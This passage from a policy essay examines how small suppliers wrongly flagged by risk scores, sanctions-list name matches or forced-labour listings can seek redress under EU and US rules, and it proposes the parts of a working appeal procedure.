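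A supplier has a better route through the public authority that supervises the buyer. Any person or company, anywhere, may submit a "substantiated concern" that a buyer is breaking the rules. Dembi Ridge could report that the roaster suspended it without the required notice, or without first weighing the harm. The authority must assess the concern within an appropriate period and give reasons for its conclusion. It can order the roaster to comply and can fine it, and a firm with a legitimate interest can ask a court to review what the authority did. But the authority probably can't make the roaster buy coffee, and a firm that has never had a contract would struggle to name a rule the roaster had broken.

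The rules on suspension also work badly for a supplier that has done nothing wrong. The suspension lasts until the supplier has dealt with the problem, but if the finding of underage workers is about a different exporter with a similar name, Dembi Ridge has no problem to deal with. The buyer must keep its decision under review, but the directive doesn't give the supplier a way to trigger that review.

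One provision could help a supplier clear its name. A buyer that wants independent verification of a small or medium-sized supplier's contractual promises has to pay for it. The supplier may show the result to other companies if the buyer agrees, or if the supplier has asked to pay part of the cost. A supplier could then use a good report that one roaster paid for to resolve the same doubt at four others.

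### Sanctions lists and people with similar names

A person or firm on the US Treasury's sanctions list can petition for removal without a lawyer or a fee, by arguing that the listing lacked a sufficient basis or that circumstances have changed. The Treasury typically sends its first questions within 90 days but has no deadline for a decision. In the EU, the Council, where member governments meet, must state its reasons for listing someone. A listed person can ask the Council to reconsider, or sue in the EU's General Court within about two months, though a judgment often takes more than a year. The success rates of both routes are unclear, because totals of removals include people who have died and outdated entries that officials have cleared.

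None of this helps Yusuf, because he isn't on any list to be removed from. If an American bank blocks his payment by mistake, he or the roaster can ask the Treasury to release the money on the grounds of mistaken identity. EU governments also have procedures for people who say a bank has frozen the wrong person's funds. If the bank has only delayed or rejected the payment, or closed the account, Yusuf has to persuade the bank itself.

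American courts have held a data company responsible for mistakes of this kind. TransUnion, a credit agency, added alerts to credit reports after comparing only first and last names with the Treasury's list. One of the people it flagged, Sergio Ramirez, could not buy a car in his own name. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could sue over inaccurate reports. The law behind the case protects consumers, so a company wrongly flagged because of its name could not have used it.

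Air travel has a model for a better remedy. Passengers whom airlines confuse with someone on an American watchlist can apply to the Department of Homeland Security for a redress number, which they enter with each later booking. If Yusuf's payments carried a similar number, each bank would not have to clear him again. The number would have to show banks that he is not the listed man, without letting the listed man copy it and use it himself. Matching it to a passport and birth date would largely achieve that.

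### Forced-labour detentions and listings

When US customs detains a shipment under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, the importer can submit evidence, protest if customs excludes the goods, and finally go to the Court of International Trade. The factory that made the goods depends on the importer to do this, and importers probably abandon many small shipments. A company on the act's list can ask the government task force that maintains the list for removal, but must show that it no longer meets the listing criteria.

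A large company can get a ban lifted by repairing a fault. US customs barred gloves from the Malaysian manufacturer Top Glove in July 2020 over signs of debt bondage, and lifted the ban in September 2021 after the company had repaid its workers more than $30 million in recruitment fees. A small thread mill that customs had mistaken for another mill could not do the same, because it would have no fault to repair.

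Reviews under the EU's forced labour regulation will probably be quicker. From December 2027, a company affected by a ban can request a review whenever it has substantial new information, and the authority has 30 working days to decide.

### The parts of a working appeal

Each of these routes lacks something. For Dembi Ridge, a complete appeal would need six parts:

1. **Notice.** The roaster tells Dembi Ridge that a score or alert contributed to the refusal, and which company supplied it.
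2. **Reasons.** The notice names the items that mattered most, such as "no written child labour policy".
3. **Access to the data.** Dembi Ridge can see each record in its file, and which values are averages.
4. **A deadline.** An answer after the harvest is little use to a coffee exporter, so the review has to finish within weeks.
5. **A reviewer who can reverse the result.** The reviewer didn't produce the score and can change it without asking the person who did.
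6. **Correction for every client.** The scoring company sends the new score to every buyer that received the old one.

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which protects individual consumers, comes closest to a full set.

| | GDPR | ESG ratings regulation | Due diligence directive, from 2029 | US credit reporting law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People, including sole traders | Rated companies | Suppliers with a contract | Consumers |
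| Notice | That a company holds their data, with exceptions | Before the first rating | Before a suspension | After a refusal based on a credit report |
| Reasons | On request | The method and the outcome of a complaint | From the authority | The main factors behind the score |
| Access to the data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deadline | One to three months | A "reasonable period" | An "appropriate period" | Usually 30 days |
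| Power to reverse | A human reviewer, then an authority or court | No duty to change the rating | The authority can order compliance | The agency must correct or delete what it can't verify |
| Correction for other clients | Yes, unless it takes disproportionate effort | No explicit duty | No | On request, for recent recipients |

Some evidence shows that such a procedure changes results. In a 2012 study, the US Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 consumers check their credit reports. About a quarter found an error that might matter, four out of five of those who disputed one had their report changed, and 13 percent of all participants saw their credit score change. These people had help reading their files, and a credit report contains standard facts that a lender can confirm. A dispute over whether a warehouse in Ethiopia treats its workers well would be harder to settle.

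Notice matters most, because nobody uses the other five parts without it. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 law review article, describes a case about job advertisements that Facebook had let employers show only to men. The women's lawyer explained why plaintiffs were hard to find: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." An exporter whose emails go unanswered is in the same position.

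### Freedom to choose, evasion and cost

Correcting a supplier's file leaves buyers free to choose whom they buy from. A right to win an order would be unworkable, since a roaster can always say that it preferred the taste of another coffee. Some buyers and lenders already have to disclose or explain their decisions, and they still choose whom to deal with. Public buyers in the EU have to tell unsuccessful bidders why they lost. EU banks have to explain rating decisions to companies applying for loans, if they ask, and American lenders have to tell small businesses within 30 days that they have refused credit.

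The freedom argument is also weaker for a scoring company than for a roaster. A scoring company's mistake, like an error in a shared audit report, can affect every client, and none of those clients chose to refuse Dembi Ridge on its own judgement.

A more serious worry is that giving reasons can help people who have something to hide. A sanctions evader who learns that one spelling of his name raised an alert will use another. A factory owner who learns that a bad grade came from a worker survey may look for the worker, and in a firm with 18 employees he will probably find them. Banks that have reported a suspicion may also have a legal duty to stay silent. These are good grounds for withholding some reasons. But an evader gains little from learning that his file has the wrong industry code, and a genuine passport sent to show that someone isn't the listed man can do little harm. A scoring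 company could disclose records and averages but keep its alert thresholds and the names of its informants secret. An independent reviewer could read the evidence on the firm's behalf in the few cases where it is confidential, as an ombudsperson at the United Nations does for people on its list of Islamic State and al-Qaida members.

The cost to small firms is the hardest objection to answer. Suppose an appeal costs Dembi Ridge $150 in staff time and translation and has a one in five chance of winning back the order. It is worthwhile only if the order would earn at least $750 in profit. At a 5 percent margin, a container earns a profit of $6,000, but a $2,000 trial order earns only $100. Appeals would so mainly help firms already close to a large order, and newcomers would gain much less.

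Cheaper procedures would help small exporters. An exporters' association could bring one complaint for 40 members if a platform had given all of them the wrong industry code. A scoring company could also accept photographed documents in the exporter's own language. A large roaster can afford to review disputes. If it flags 500 suppliers a year, one in ten disputes the result and each dispute takes two hours, the reviews take 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks of one employee's time.

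### Rules for the companies that sell the scores

Regulating the scoring companies would spare small firms from appealing to each buyer separately. Katyal argued for codes of conduct, published assessments of an algorithm's effects and protection for whistleblowers, because American lawmakers were reluctant to act and trade secrecy kept outsiders from examining the software. The EU has since regulated part of the market through its ESG ratings regulation, which could be a base for further rules. Under its preamble, the European Commission should review whether the rules should also cover more companies that sell ESG data. That review would be the natural place to include news alerts on suppliers. The Commission could also require companies to send corrections to every client, and extend the protection to sole traders.

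The due diligence directive has a similar gap. Independent verifiers who inspect suppliers must have relevant expertise, be free of conflicts of interest and be accountable for the quality of their work, and the Commission must publish criteria for judging them. The directive also lets buyers rely on "digital solutions" but sets no comparable standard for these tools.

Stricter rules could backfire, because a scoring company that has to contact every firm it rates may stop rating those it can't reach. Many of these will be small exporters in poorer economies. Dembi Ridge would then be unrated, which helps only if buyers don't block unrated firms. Rules for scoring companies would therefore need a matching rule that buyers can't refuse a firm because it has no score.

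The Commission could write such a rule into its due diligence guidelines, which are due in July 2027 and must cover responsible ways of leaving a supplier, the assessment of risk factors, and digital tools. The guidelines could advise buyers not to suspend anyone based on a filled-in score, to include reasons in the notice, and to reopen a decision when the supplier sends new evidence. Guidelines don't bind companies as a law does, but a supervisor could hardly fine a buyer for following them.

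National parliaments could go further than the directive when they turn it into law, which they must do by July 2028. They cannot widen the complaints procedure, because the directive requires countries to keep it uniform. That restriction does not cover the rules on suspension or on concerns that firms bring to the authorities, so a country could require buyers to give a suspended supplier written reasons and a chance to reply.
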